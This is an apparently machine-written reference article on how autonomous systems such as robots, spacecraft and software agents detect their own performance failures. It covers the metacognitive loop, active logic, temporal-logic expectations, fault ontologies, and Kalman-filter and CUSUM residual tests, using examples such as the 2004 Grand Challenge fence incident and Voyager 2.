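# Self-Monitoring of Performance in Autonomous Systems

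## Why a system can fail without noticing

Self-monitoring of performance is the ability of an autonomous system, such as a robot, spacecraft or software agent, to check while it runs whether it is doing as well as it should. To do this, the system compares what is happening with a description of what should be happening. Most machines already collect plenty of observations, since they need sensors to act at all. Designers can more easily leave out the description, because a machine can work for a long time without it, until something happens that they did not foresee. Control engineers, planning researchers, roboticists and, more recently, developers of language-model agents have all worked on this problem, mostly under different names.

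### The fence and the satellite

*Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) describes two machines that failed because they lacked such a statement. One was a driverless vehicle in the 2004 Grand Challenge, a desert race held by the US defence research agency DARPA. It kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. The paper does not name the vehicle, but it was probably Team Caltech's Chevy Tahoe, which went off course and through a fence at mile 1.3, according to Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* (2004). According to DARPA's summary, quoted in a rival team's note, *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004), the vehicle tried to get back to the road, could not get through the fence a second time, and stopped only when DARPA disabled it by command.

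Nobody had written down the expectation that the vehicle's position should change if the way is clear and the engine is pushing. When that expectation failed, a check on the sensors alone might well have passed, because in Anderson and Perlis's account nothing need have been broken. The sensors showed no obstacle, and driving forward was a sensible choice on those readings. Anderson and Perlis propose comparing expected and actual progress in an imagined search-and-rescue robot, which would start a recovery procedure whenever it made no progress although its sonar showed no obstacle.

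Noticing the failure would not have been enough by itself. Another vehicle in the same race, SciAutonics I, left the route at mile 0.75 and stood still for 90 minutes while its sensors searched for the route. It seems to have detected that it was lost but had no response that worked. Anderson and Perlis claim only that noticing would have been the first step.

The essay's other example is a satellite whose operators told it to turn towards an object away from Earth but did not tell it to turn back. Once it had turned, no further command could reach it, and they lost it. The essay gives neither name nor date, so the story is best taken as an illustration, but NASA has documented a near-equivalent. On 21 July 2023, according to NASA JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023), a series of planned commands accidentally pointed Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth. At a distance of more than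 12 billion miles, that cut contact in both directions. As a backstop, the spacecraft is programmed to reset its orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on 15 October. The ground team restored contact before then by using a dish in Canberra to "shout" a command at the misaligned antenna. It took 37 hours to learn that the command had worked.

A scheduled reset involves no expectation of contact. It runs on its date whether or not contact has failed, and it would have left Voyager 2 cut off for almost three months. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the Voyager mission, also build systems that explicitly expect regular contact. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes an onboard countdown timer, usually set to several days, that restarts every time a command arrives from Earth. If the timer reaches zero, the software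 is programmed to treat the spacecraft as unable to receive commands and begins to reconfigure it. On Cassini, the Saturn orbiter, the response began by switching off non-essential equipment and pointing the main antenna at the Sun. It then waited 15 hours for the ground team to get through. If no command came, it swapped radio units in stages, with pauses of five to seven hours, and repeated the loop until one arrived.

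The timer does not need to identify the cause of a failure. Morgan lists several possible causes of a lost uplink, including a failed ground antenna, radio interference, a pointing error and a mistaken command that switches off the radio. She also says that JPL does not usually require fault protection to cover operator errors. The timer detects some of them anyway, because it checks whether commands are arriving from the ground, and any of these causes would stop them.

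### Expectations, anomalies and perturbations

An expectation is an explicit statement of what a system should observe about itself or the results of its actions if all is going well. An anomaly is a mismatch between an expectation and an observation. A perturbation is any change in the world or the system that affects performance. For Anderson and Perlis, performance includes the speed of reasoning as well as success at the task. A system is brittle if it fails completely when an unanticipated perturbation takes it even slightly outside its specification. A system's self-model is its stored description of its own parts, abilities, actions and normal behaviour.

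A fence across a vehicle's path is a perturbation whatever the vehicle's software contains, but it causes an anomaly only if the software has an expectation that the fence can violate. Anderson and Perlis write that a perturbation "will cause an anomaly", which is true only of a system that already has the right expectations.

The usual alternative is to list the likely faults in advance and write a response to each. Anderson and Perlis grant that designers can often do this, but doubt that it is the most effective strategy in the long run. A designer who uses expectations must still think of forward progress, but that is much easier than thinking of invisible fences, because a vehicle can get stuck in countless ways and there are rather few ways to describe its not being stuck. The designer also doesn't have to write every expectation by hand. In a 2007 follow-up, *Toward Domain-Neutral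 Human-Level Metacognition*, Anderson, Schmill and colleagues have the system generate expectations from what it is doing at the time (a braking vehicle should get different readings from an accelerating one) and allow it to learn some of them.

### The metacognitive loop and the three levels

Anderson and Perlis call their remedy the metacognitive loop, or MCL. The system notes an anomaly by comparing its expectations with what it observes, then assesses it by estimating how serious it is and what probably caused it. Next, it guides a response into place, which can be anything from recalibrating a sensor to retraining a whole module, and continues monitoring, including the repair itself. For example, if a user does not answer a question within the expected time, their dialogue program ALFRED repeats the question. If there is still no answer, it asks whether everything is all right, and after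 that it stops expecting an answer. When an anomaly matches nothing on the system's stored list, the loop falls back on asking for help, trial and error, or giving up and turning to another task, so noticing an anomaly can help even when the system cannot explain it. Anderson and Perlis want the loop to be simple and fast, because a monitor that deliberates at length can itself get bogged down.

Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, locate such a loop in a model with three levels. The system acts in its environment at the ground level, reasons about the task and selects those actions at the object level, and reasons about that reasoning at the meta level. Monitoring carries information from the object level up to the meta level, and control runs back down. Their basic case is a planner that always has a current best plan and could improve it by planning for longer. The meta level decides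 when more planning is no longer worth the delay, and it can do this without perceiving the outside world. In the fence example, the vehicle pushes at the fence on the ground level, while the object level keeps selecting "forward" because its readings show open ground. A meta level could have marked those readings as suspect. Cox and Raja warn, however, that meta-level control can interfere with performance on the ground, so designers have to choose which decisions justify it. Some useful monitors also work at a much lower level. The command-loss timer, for example, just counts down, without any reasoning about reasoning.

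### The question of 2005

Anderson and Perlis ended with a research question for each step of their loop. For the noting step, they asked which kinds of expectations, at which levels of a system's architecture, are most important to track, and how to represent them so that anomalies are easy to see. They also asked how much self-knowledge this takes, of what kind and in what form. In 2005 they had only parts of an answer. In their experiments with a program that learns from rewards, the time between rewards was a much better indicator of trouble than the average reward. Someone had also suggested to them that having to state expectations would expose more problems at the design stage.

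A system needs very little self-knowledge to monitor itself. In *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, which records a 2004 meeting, Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri distinguish self-monitoring from explicit self-awareness and self-explanation. Self-monitoring, in their usage, means that a system watches, evaluates and intervenes in its own processes. It requires no general reasoning, and they give operating systems and insects as examples. Explicit self-awareness requires a full self-model that the system's general reasoning can use and communicate. Self-explanation, the ability to recount and justify one's actions, requires neither a full self-model nor general reasoning about it. They add that a system can be adaptive and robust without explicit self-awareness, although many researchers expect greater robustness to require it. The command-loss timer, which has one number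 and one rule, is close to the minimum.

The kind of self-knowledge is harder to define. In *Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems*, Lewis, Chandra and colleagues (2015) adapt a scheme from the psychologist Ulric Neisser into five levels: awareness of stimuli, of interactions, of time, of goals, and of the system's own awareness. These levels describe what a system can find out while it runs. Lewis and colleagues do not call a system self-aware if it has knowledge about itself but cannot update it. That criterion is too narrow for someone who has to write expectations, because a fixed number that an engineer set before launch can also expose a failure. It is more useful to sort self-knowledge by what it is about. The following division into five kinds is this reference's own.

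- How its parts normally behave. A spacecraft's power supply has a normal voltage, and on Cassini a drop below a set threshold, if it lasted long enough, triggered a response.
- What its actions should bring about. Driving forward should change a vehicle's position.
- How its reasoning should proceed. Anderson and Perlis treat the passage of enough time without progress on a goal as an anomaly in its own right, even if no single step of the reasoning has gone wrong.
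- What it can and cannot do. A system needs this to decide whether to attempt a task at all, and when to ask for help.
- Which assumptions it rests on. JPL's fault protection assumes that only one fault occurs at a time, and treats whatever else it detects during the response as a symptom of that fault. If two faults do coincide, it will misread the second.

Knowledge of assumptions is probably the hardest of these to supply, because a system can pass every other check while an assumption is false. Anderson and Perlis illustrate this with MarSciE, an imagined Mars rover that classifies rocks. At a desert test site it was right more than 90% of the time, but on Mars it labels nearly everything "unknown". The loop makes it analyse some rocks of known type, and it gets them all right, so its instruments and classifying routines are sound. The remaining possibility is that its categories don't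 fit Mars. The rover looks for patterns in the unknown samples, finds four natural groups, and sends them to Earth for advice. Anderson and Perlis conceded that such a rover was beyond the state of the art in 2005, though they thought comparing performance with expectation was the simple part. The difficult part was getting the rover to represent its categories as something that might not fit Mars.

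### Self-monitoring and supervision

MarSciE's trouble would have been obvious to the scientists on Earth from the first page of results. But they are supervising, which differs from self-monitoring even when it catches the same failure. In self-monitoring, the expectation, observation and comparison are all inside the system, and the result can change what the system does next. In supervision, people or another system hold the expectation and make the comparison from outside, as DARPA did when it disabled the vehicle at the fence.

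Distance and delay often determine whether a designer can rely on people outside the system to handle a fault. Morgan writes that the general rule at JPL is for the spacecraft to handle a fault on board only if a response from the ground is impractical or would come too late. The ground team handles all other faults, and in every case it makes the diagnosis and restores normal operation. She gives the example of a valve on Cassini that fails to close after the fuel tanks have been pressurised. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first measurement arrived on Earth, because signals from Saturn take more than an hour.

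Poor self-monitoring also increases the need for supervision. *Self-aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bellman, Landauer and colleagues, 2020) says that NASA keeps the Mars rover Curiosity under tight human control because the rover is bad at assessing its own situation, and that this limits its autonomy. Radio signals take between 4 and 24 minutes to reach it, and it can pursue only limited classes of unexpected opportunities without its operators. Better self-monitoring would not remove the need for operators, though. The paper also discusses insulin pumps and pacemakers, and the ability it emphasises most for such devices is recognising when to ask for help, which uses self-monitoring to call in supervision.

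### Wrong by which standard

A system always fails by some standard, which may be its own prediction, the goal someone assigned to it, or what its designers intended. The vehicle at the fence would have failed by any of these. But the satellite failed only by the intention of the people who built it and wanted to keep using it. It met its assigned goal by turning to the object as commanded, and any prediction it made about where it would be pointing was correct.

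Anderson and Perlis say that the MarSciE rover is "operating exactly as designed", and they are right in that its program returns "unknown" for a rock that fits none of its categories, as the programmers intended. But nobody intended the rover to report almost nothing, and it fails at its goal of helping scientists understand the planet's geology. The only standard it could apply unaided is whether its predictions hold, so if it has no prediction about how many rocks should come out as unknown, it can't detect this failure on its own.

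A system can also do well and still not match its own prediction. Anderson, Schmill and colleagues count progress as an anomaly whether it is faster or slower than expected. Faster-than-expected progress means that the prediction was inaccurate or that conditions have improved.

A machine can apply some of these standards more fully than others. It can compute its own predictions. It can check its goal only if the goal is stored in a form it can use. Lewis and colleagues accordingly reserve "goal awareness" for systems that can access their goals and reason about them, so goals that are only implicit in the design do not count. A machine cannot check its designers' intention, except where the designers have turned part of it into an expectation, as in Anderson and Perlis's remedy for the satellite. The command the satellite was carrying out did not include frequent communication with Earth.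 That was a general expectation for a machine of its kind, and someone would have had to build it in before launch.

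## How to write an expectation so that its violation is easy to see

An expectation built in before launch must be written in a form that a program can check, such as "whenever the drive command is forward and the sonar shows no obstacle, the measured position changes by at least two metres within ten seconds." A vehicle pushing against a fence that its sonar has not detected would violate this after ten seconds. A program could not check "the vehicle should make progress", because it doesn't specify which measurement would show progress, how much would be enough, or how long to wait.

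To be checkable, an expectation must be stored explicitly and use the same terms as the observations. If position arrives as coordinates, the expectation must be about coordinates, or another component must translate. A finite period of observation must also be able to contradict the expectation. Designers can easily break this last condition by accident. For example, "the vehicle eventually reaches the goal" sounds precise but fails the condition, because the vehicle could always arrive later.

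### The missed lunch

Anderson and Perlis turn anomalies into contradictions. The system asserts what it expects, perception supplies what it observes, and if one is the negation of the other, something is wrong. They do this in active logic, a formalism in which every inference takes one time step. A consequence has no effect until the system has derived it and added it to its knowledge base, the store of what it currently believes, whereas a textbook logic treats all the consequences of a set of axioms as given.

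The current time is one of those beliefs, and a clock rule moves it forward by one at each step. An inheritance rule carries the other beliefs forward, except for any belief whose direct negation is also present. If P and ¬P (not P) are both in the knowledge base at step i, a conflict-recognition rule adds the statement Contra(i, P, ¬P) at the next step.

In the example, B is waiting in a restaurant for A, who is due at noon. B's knowledge base holds the expectation Expect(See(A), 12:00) and a general rule that turns an expectation into an assertion when its time comes: (Expect(x, t) ∧ Now(t)) → Assert(x). B's eyes supply ¬See(A). If A is late and each step takes one minute, the reasoning runs as follows.

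| Time | What happens in the knowledge base |
|---|---|
| 11:59 | ¬See(A) and the expectation stand side by side. They don't conflict, because the expectation is about noon. |
| 12:00 | Now(12:00) matches the due time, so the rule fires. Its conclusion takes one step to arrive. |
| 12:01 | Assert(See(A)) appears. |
| 12:02 | See(A) appears, while ¬See(A) is still there. |
| 12:03 | Contra(12:02, See(A), ¬See(A)) appears. Neither See(A) nor ¬See(A) carries over from the previous step. |

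B then compares the anomaly with a stored list of types, identifies it as a missed appointment, and phones A, the first option listed for that type. The alarm comes three steps after the due time. That would be slow at one step per minute, but Anderson and Perlis note that working systems are much faster.

The derivation depends on having ¬See(A) in the knowledge base. Anderson and Perlis don't want perception to report everything it fails to see, but they think it useful to report the absence of something the system is looking for. A designer who writes an expectation therefore also has to provide an observation that can contradict it. Suppose a vehicle's software expects forward movement, but its position component sends a message only when the position changes. If a fence stopped the vehicle, no message would contradict the expectation, however long the vehicle stayed there.

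The contradiction also doesn't show which belief is wrong. A may be late, but B may also be in the wrong restaurant or sitting behind a pillar. A system using active logic doesn't assume that the newer information is more reliable, and it drops both beliefs until it has looked into the matter. Active logic also avoids a well-known problem in classical logic, where any statement follows from P and ¬P. *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition* (Perlis and Cox, 2012) describes a formal semantics for active logic in which this no longer holds.

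Checking for contradictions in this way takes little computation, because the system only looks up whether the negation of a belief is also in the knowledge base. A full consistency check would have to find every set of beliefs that can't all be true together, including sets whose conflict appears only after a long chain of inference. For a sufficiently expressive language, that problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves it in every case. Anderson and Perlis add that a real agent can reason only with the conclusions it has already reached.

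The drawback is that indirect contradictions go unnoticed. Suppose that at eleven o'clock B already believes that A's train arrives at 12:30 and that A can't reach the restaurant before the train arrives. Together these beliefs rule out lunch at noon. But neither is the negation of anything in the knowledge base, so B discovers the problem only after walking to the restaurant. Perlis and Cox explain that ALMA, the program that runs active logic, needs a step for each inference when it works from P, P → Q and Q → R to R, while a language such as Prolog would derive R immediately. ALMA therefore takes about ten steps to detect a conflict that lies ten inferences deep.

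Anderson and Perlis reply that an indirect contradiction that causes trouble may sooner or later lead to a direct one. Waiting for that is acceptable when little is at stake, but less so when the pressure in a fuel tank is rising. The designer can shorten the wait by stating the expectation in the same terms as the sensor's reports, so that comparing the two takes few or no inferences.

The lunch rule is also weak because it tests a single moment. It would raise an alarm if a friend arrived at five past twelve, or if he arrived at ten to twelve but was washing his hands at noon. Most expectations about machines concern a stretch of time, so they need a notation that can express one.

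### Always, eventually and within 60 seconds

Temporal logic provides such a notation. It adds to ordinary logic operators that apply to a run, the sequence of states a system passes through. "Always p" is true if p holds in every state from now on, and "eventually p" is true if p holds in at least one of them. A time bound restricts either operator to an interval. B's expectation could become "B sees A at some point between 11:50 and 12:10", which covers both the late friend and the clean one.

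The bound also determines whether the expectation can fail at all. No finite run can refute "the robot eventually reaches the goal", because even a robot that has been driving for ten hours without getting there might reach it in the next second. By contrast, "the robot reaches the goal within 60 seconds" is false once 60 seconds have passed without success, and a monitor needs only a clock and a goal sensor to establish this. A finite run can refute an "always" expectation but can't confirm it. For example, a single reading of 0.4 metres refutes "the clearance is always above 0.5 metres".

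A deadline for reaching a goal lets the monitor detect a failure while the system can still respond. Without one, the monitor could still declare the goal missed when the mission ends, for example because the battery runs out, but that would be too late. The deadline has to be chosen carefully. If it is too short, the monitor raises false alarms, and if it is too long, a stuck robot wastes time before the monitor detects the problem. When measurements are noisy, choosing the limits is a statistical problem.

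Computer scientists have worked out in general which properties a monitor can settle. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, in *PSL Model Checking and Run-Time Verification via Testers* (2006), call a property monitorable after a given stretch of observation if some finite continuation would show it to be true or false. If none would, further monitoring is pointless. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), use monitors with three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. They call a property monitorable if a definite verdict remains possible whatever has happened so far. This class includes every safety property (one whose violations always show in finite time) and every co-safety property (one whose fulfilment always shows in finite time). They showed that it also includes some properties that are neither.

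| Expectation | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clearance is always above 0.5 m | Yes | No | Yes |
| The robot eventually reaches the goal | No | Yes | Yes |
| The robot reaches the goal within 60 seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The clearance is always above 0.5 m, and the robot eventually reaches the goal | Only through the clearance | No | Yes |
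| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No | No |

For self-monitoring, "monitorable" is too weak a requirement. "The robot eventually reaches the goal" is monitorable because a monitor can report success, but it can never produce an anomaly. The combined expectation about clearance and goal is more misleading. Its monitor will sometimes raise an alarm, so it appears to work, but it will never raise one for a robot that is stuck but keeping its clearance. A designer should check that each way of failing shows in finite time, and add a deadline where it doesn't. In the last row, "every request gets an answer within five seconds" would be enough. The dialogue program ALFRED has such a limit on how long it waits for a user's reply.

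An expectation also needs conditions for when it applies. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, builds them into the notation. Her agents check themselves with expressions in an interval temporal logic, and each expression can have four parts. For a delivery robot, the four parts might look like this:

- A past event that switches the check on: the robot has accepted a parcel.
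- A property that should then hold in some interval: the parcel arrives within ten minutes.
- Future events that either leave the property unaffected or make it pointless: a second order changes nothing, but if the customer cancels, the deadline no longer matters.
- An optional countermeasure if the property fails: the robot plans another route, or replaces the component that plans its routes.

Without the third part, every cancelled order would end in a false alarm.

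Costantini contrasts her approach with the metacognitive loop (MCL), which she describes as continually monitoring the agent's whole state. Her agents monitor only what the designer considers relevant for safe operation, and they check each condition when needed or at a frequency the designer sets. This takes less computation, but an agent that checks a condition every 30 seconds can miss a violation for up to 30 seconds. The approach also depends heavily on the designer's judgement of what is relevant, because it gives designers a better notation for their requirements but still leaves them to think of the requirements. Costantini quotes an assessment that specifying what to monitor is "the biggest bottleneck" to using runtime verification successfully.

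### Narrow passes and clear failures

Signal temporal logic applies the operators of temporal logic to measured quantities and gives each expectation a number called its robustness value. The value is positive if the observations satisfy the expectation and negative if they violate it, and its size is the margin. It therefore distinguishes a vehicle that has moved 1.9 of the required two metres from one that hasn't moved, whereas a true-or-false verdict is the same for both.

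The calculation starts from simple comparisons such as "x is at least c", whose robustness is x − c. "And" takes the smaller of its two parts' values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value over the interval, because one bad moment breaks it, and "eventually" takes the highest, because one good moment fulfils it.

Suppose a slow vehicle should get at least two metres from its starting point within ten seconds, and it measures its displacement every two seconds.

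| | 2 s | 4 s | 6 s | 8 s | 10 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ground | 0.8 m | 1.6 m | 2.4 m | 3.2 m | 4.0 m | 4.0 − 2 = +2.0 m |
| Mud | 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 1.3 m | 1.8 m | 2.3 m | 2.3 − 2 = +0.3 m |
| Fence | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 m |

The vehicle in the mud meets the expectation, but its margin has fallen from 2.0 metres to 0.3, which can serve as a warning before anything has failed. The margin also shows how far to trust the verdict. If any displacement reading could be wrong by half a metre, the pass in the mud is uncertain, but the failure at the fence is too large for that error to explain.

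A monitor can sometimes report a violation before the deadline by using the vehicle's known limits. If the vehicle's top speed is 0.5 metres per second, then at the eight-second reading at the fence it can cover at most one more metre before the deadline. It needs to cover 1.6, so the monitor can report the violation two seconds early.

Margins in different units, however, cannot be compared directly. If an expectation requires two metres of movement and a battery voltage of at least 22 volts, nobody can say whether a margin of 0.3 metres is smaller than one of 1.2 volts without first choosing a conversion between metres and volts. The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a typical range for that quantity, but the robustness value then depends partly on the ranges chosen.

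### Is the sensor broken or the expectation wrong?

A contradiction shows that something is wrong, and a robustness value shows by how much, but the system also needs to know what kind of problem it has. Perlis's group at Maryland tried to supply a vocabulary for this that would work for any machine. In *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, Schmill, Oates and colleagues describe a version of MCL that a designer attaches to an existing system, the host. The host declares its sensors, actions and expectations, and MCL connects these to three ontologies, which are hierarchies of linked concepts. The ontologies cover signs that something is wrong (indications), possible causes (failures) and possible repairs (responses).

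Together the ontologies form a Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain statements whose links carry conditional probabilities. *Self-adjusting autonomous systems* (Cox and Perlis, 2011) describes every statement as either true or false. An indication is true if the system has observed it. A failure is true if it has occurred, which the system can't observe and has to infer. A response is true if it is likely to repair the failure.

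Schmill and colleagues illustrate the network with a program that learns from rewards as it moves about a grid. When the program steps into a square where it has learned to find a reward, it has three expectations: that it will receive the reward, that its horizontal position will fall by one, and that its vertical position will stay the same. But someone has moved the reward, so none arrives, although both position readings are as expected.

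In the indications ontology, the violated expectation activates general descriptions of the violation, that the reading concerned a reward and that it stayed unchanged when it should have changed. These combine into the event "reward not received", which links to two possible causes in the failures ontology, a sensor failure and a model error. A sensor failure can mean that the sensor reports nothing or gives faulty data. A model error can mean, among other things, that the program's predictions no longer fit the world. The last set of links leads to general responses, such as "modify predictive models", and then to actions this host can take. It can explore more, learn faster, or discard everything it has learned about rewards and start again.

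An earlier version of MCL mapped violations directly to responses. Schmill and colleagues added failures as an intermediate step because one indication can point to several failures, and some failures are suspected only when several indications occur together.

The missing reward alone can't show whether the sensor is broken or the prediction is outdated. The position readings don't help much, because they would show that the program moved in either case. The answer depends on how likely each failure was beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward sensor has a 1% chance of being dead and that any given reward has a 5% chance of having moved. After one missing reward, the odds are five to one that the reward has moved. If the program then visits a second square and finds no reward there either, a dead sensor would explain both results, with a probability of 1%. Otherwise both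 rewards must have moved, which has a probability of 5% times 5%, or 0.25%, if they move independently. The odds are now four to one for the dead sensor. But if the rewards usually move together, the second visit does little to separate the two explanations. The network can do this arithmetic, but its answers are only as good as the probabilities that the designers put in or that the system has learned.

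To choose a response, MCL multiplies the response's cost, which the host declares, by the probability that it will fail:

expected cost = cost × (1 − probability that the response corrects the anomaly)

Schmill and colleagues write that MCL evaluates and tries responses in reverse order of expected cost, presumably lowest first. Suppose more exploration has a cost of 1 and a 20% chance of working, so its expected cost is 0.8. A full restart of learning has a cost of 10 and a 70% chance of working, so its expected cost is 3. The program would try exploration first, even though it will probably fail, because little is lost if it does.

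This formula counts a response's cost only when the response fails, so a repair that is certain to work has an expected cost of zero, whatever its actual cost. It would rank a guaranteed repair with a cost of 1,000 ahead of a repair with a cost of 1 and a 95% chance of working. Dividing the cost by the probability of success would avoid this. Cox and Perlis write instead that MCL picks the response with the highest expected utility, but they don't give a formula.

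If the anomaly comes back, or the host reports that the repair hasn't worked, MCL lowers its belief in that response, possibly to zero. It then adds any new indications, recalculates the whole network and recommends the next candidate. A failed repair therefore counts as evidence about the cause. For example, if the program relearns its rewards from scratch and still never receives any, a broken sensor becomes more plausible. Deciding when to give up on a repair is hard because some repairs take time, some need feedback from the host and some work only by chance. Schmill and colleagues left that decision to further research.

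### Do a few failure types suffice?

All this rests on the claim that machines fail in a small number of general ways. Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues make the claim most strongly in *The Metacognitive Loop*, where they argue that, at a useful level of abstraction, possible failures "form a finite core of modest size" and that their ontologies can accommodate nearly every anomaly. Besides the loop's usual fallbacks, such as asking for help or giving up, their general responses include checking the equipment, confirming the data, starting training and shutting down. They contrast this with the established engineering approach, fault detection, isolation and recovery, whose fixes they consider too specific to transfer between domains.

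*Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems* (Schmill, Josyula and colleagues, 2007) describes a program that plays Bolo, a computer game with simulated tanks. The program's simple plan for capturing gun emplacements, called pillboxes, is to drive over them. This works on neutral pillboxes, but an armed one destroys the tank and so violates the expectation that the tank will survive. MCL classifies this as an "unanticipated state change" because a true-or-false state variable changed when it should have stayed the same. The network's possible diagnoses are a faulty sensor, which is unlikely, and a model error. The repair is to build a new model of armed pillboxes and then a plan that fires on them before driving over them.

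The other host is the dialogue program ALFRED, which takes orders for a simulated railway. A user tells it to send the Boston train to New York, sees it send the wrong one, and says "No". ALFRED's record of the user's intentions then contains a contradiction. Since MCL expects that record to be consistent, this again counts as an unanticipated state change and leads to a model error. ALFRED first drops the older intention and asks for a new command, which lets the conversation continue but doesn't prevent the same mistake. When the user repeats the order and another contradiction appears, the network moves to its other hypothesis, that ALFRED is carrying out commands wrongly. ALFRED then revisits its assumption that any train in Boston would do and chooses a different train.

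So one abstract description covers a destroyed tank and a misunderstood passenger order. But "unanticipated state change" is broad enough to cover most violations of most expectations, and the network contributes less as its categories get wider. In the tank game, much of the useful work didn't use the general vocabulary. According to Haidarian and colleagues, the program compared the pillboxes it had captured with those that had destroyed its tank, and found that they differed in armour. It had no record of any action that reduces armour, so it ranked its actions by how likely they were to do so and tried them until one worked. A different host would need its own way of doing this. The claim is safest for responses such as asking for help, which are available in almost any situation because they don't depend on the diagnosis.

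The experiments also provide less evidence about the general vocabulary than they might seem to. Haidarian and colleagues cite their pilot studies as preliminary evidence that MCL works across domains and anomalies. But in the 2007 paper, Schmill and colleagues explain that they developed the MCL components for their pilot studies together with the hosts, using rules based on detailed knowledge of how each host worked. Those studies can show that noting, assessing and guiding improve performance, but not that the same set of failure types would serve a new host. Schmill and colleagues describe the ontologies in the 2007 paper as "still very much under development" and expect to revise them as more examples come in. In their later paper, they also concede that the program on the grid has so few possible failures and repairs that a designer could easily have anticipated and programmed them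 all.

They were building a simulated Mars rover as a harder test. It had seven actions and a total of eight sensors and state variables, and it derived simple expectations from its models of what each action does. Experimenters could disturb it from outside, for example by blocking a route between two waypoints, or from inside, by making a sensor malfunction. They planned to connect the rover to ALFRED and to a component that enforces security rules, so that failures could also arise from interactions between the parts. For example, a user might ask for an image that the security rules withhold.

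By 2012, Perlis and Cox reported that they had attached a prototype of the general MCL to real and simulated rovers, search-and-rescue robots, a simulated air traffic control system and a dialogue system. They still describe it as a hypothesis that the same core code will serve many applications. Testing it took considerable work in each domain. To build the ontologies for dialogue, the group reviewed research on human conversation and ran experiments in which people talked to chatbots. They write that MCL improved performance in every type of system they had tried, but they give no figures for the rover. Cox, Oates and Perlis are franker about the field in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, where they use MCL as one of two examples of approaches that "suffer from numerous problems and lack of detail".

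In a direct test, experimenters would attach the network unchanged to a host that was not used in designing it, introduce known faults, and count how often the network identifies the right one. They would also compare the network with a much simpler procedure that tries the host's repairs in order, from least to most demanding. If the host recovered just as quickly with the simple procedure, the designer could leave out the failure types and keep only the expectations and the list of repairs.

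## Expectations about sensors, actuators and position

An expectation about a sensor has to allow for noise. If a vehicle's software predicts a speed of 10.0 metres per second and the sensor reads 10.1, probably nothing is wrong, but if it reads 15.0, something almost certainly is. Engineers call the difference between a predicted and a measured value a residual. Most autonomous machines already compute residuals to correct their estimates of position and speed, so to monitor a sensor, the designer mainly needs to add a rule for when a residual is too large.

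### When a residual is too large

Many machines compute their residuals with a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings. The filter runs three steps each time a reading arrives.

1. It predicts the current state from the last estimate: x⁻ = Fx, where F is a model of how the state changes. The variance of this prediction is P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q. Here P is the variance of the last estimate, and Q allows for changes that the model can't predict, such as gusts of wind.
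2. It compares the reading z with the prediction. The residual, known in this setting as the innovation, is ν = z − Hx⁻, where H converts a state into the reading it should produce. If all is well, the innovation has a covariance of S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R, where R is the variance of the sensor's own noise.
3. It corrects the estimate by a share of the innovation: x = x⁻ + Kν, with K = P⁻HᵀS⁻¹. The noisier the sensor, the smaller the correction.

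For a single speed, these are all ordinary numbers, and F and H can both be 1. If the prediction has a variance of 0.05 and the sensor a variance of 0.04, then S = 0.09, so innovations have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second.

The monitor then calculates the normalised squared innovation, νᵀS⁻¹ν, which for a single quantity is ν²/S. If the model is right and the noise is normally distributed, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each value in the reading. With one degree of freedom, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 3.84 is the threshold for a 5% test. If the predicted speed is 10.0 and the sensor reads 10.9, the innovation is 0.9 and the statistic is 0.81/0.09 = 9, which is above the threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm.

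Dividing by S also removes the units, so a monitor can combine several sensors in one statistic, with a higher threshold (7.81 for three values). The robustness values of temporal logic keep their units.

### 1,800 false alarms an hour

A 5% test produces many false alarms because the monitor repeats it with every reading. At ten readings a second, it runs 36,000 tests an hour and raises about 1,800 false alarms from a sensor in perfect order. Even the 10.9 reading is less unusual than it looks, since a statistic of 9 or more comes up by chance in 0.27% of readings, or about 97 times an hour.

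The designer could reduce false alarms to about one an hour by raising the threshold to 17.6, which corresponds to an innovation of 1.26 metres per second, but the monitor would then miss most small faults. If something shifted all the residuals by 0.3 metres per second, noise would take more than two minutes on average to push one of them over the threshold.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, uses the fact that noise goes up and down while a fault usually pushes the residuals the same way each time. It keeps a running total g and updates it with every reading:

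g = max(0, g + ν/√S − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total g exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, which designers usually set to half the shift they want to detect, pulls the total back towards zero when the residuals are only noise. A second total tracks readings that are too low in the same way. With k = 0.5, the single reading of 10.9 adds 2.5 to the total, and about five ordinary readings bring it back down. But if every reading is 0.3 metres per second too high, the total grows by 0.5 each time on average and reaches a limit of 9.3 after 19 readings.

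The table compares the three tests at ten readings a second. The figures are approximate and assume that the noise is normally distributed and independent between readings.

| Test | False alarms per hour | Average time to detect a lasting shift of 0.3 m/s | Average time to detect a lasting shift of 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading, threshold 3.84 | 1,800 | 0.6 s | 0.1 s |
| Single reading, threshold 17.6 | 1 | 2 min 20 s | 0.1 s |
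| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 9.3 | 1 | 1.9 s | 0.3 s |

CUSUM eliminates nearly all of the 5% test's false alarms but adds a delay of about a second. It is too slow where a large fault must be detected in less than 0.3 seconds, so designers often run it alongside a single-reading test with a high threshold. Real noise also tends to differ from what the table assumes, because successive errors are often similar, for instance when a wheel slips for several seconds. CUSUM will count these errors as evidence of a fault.

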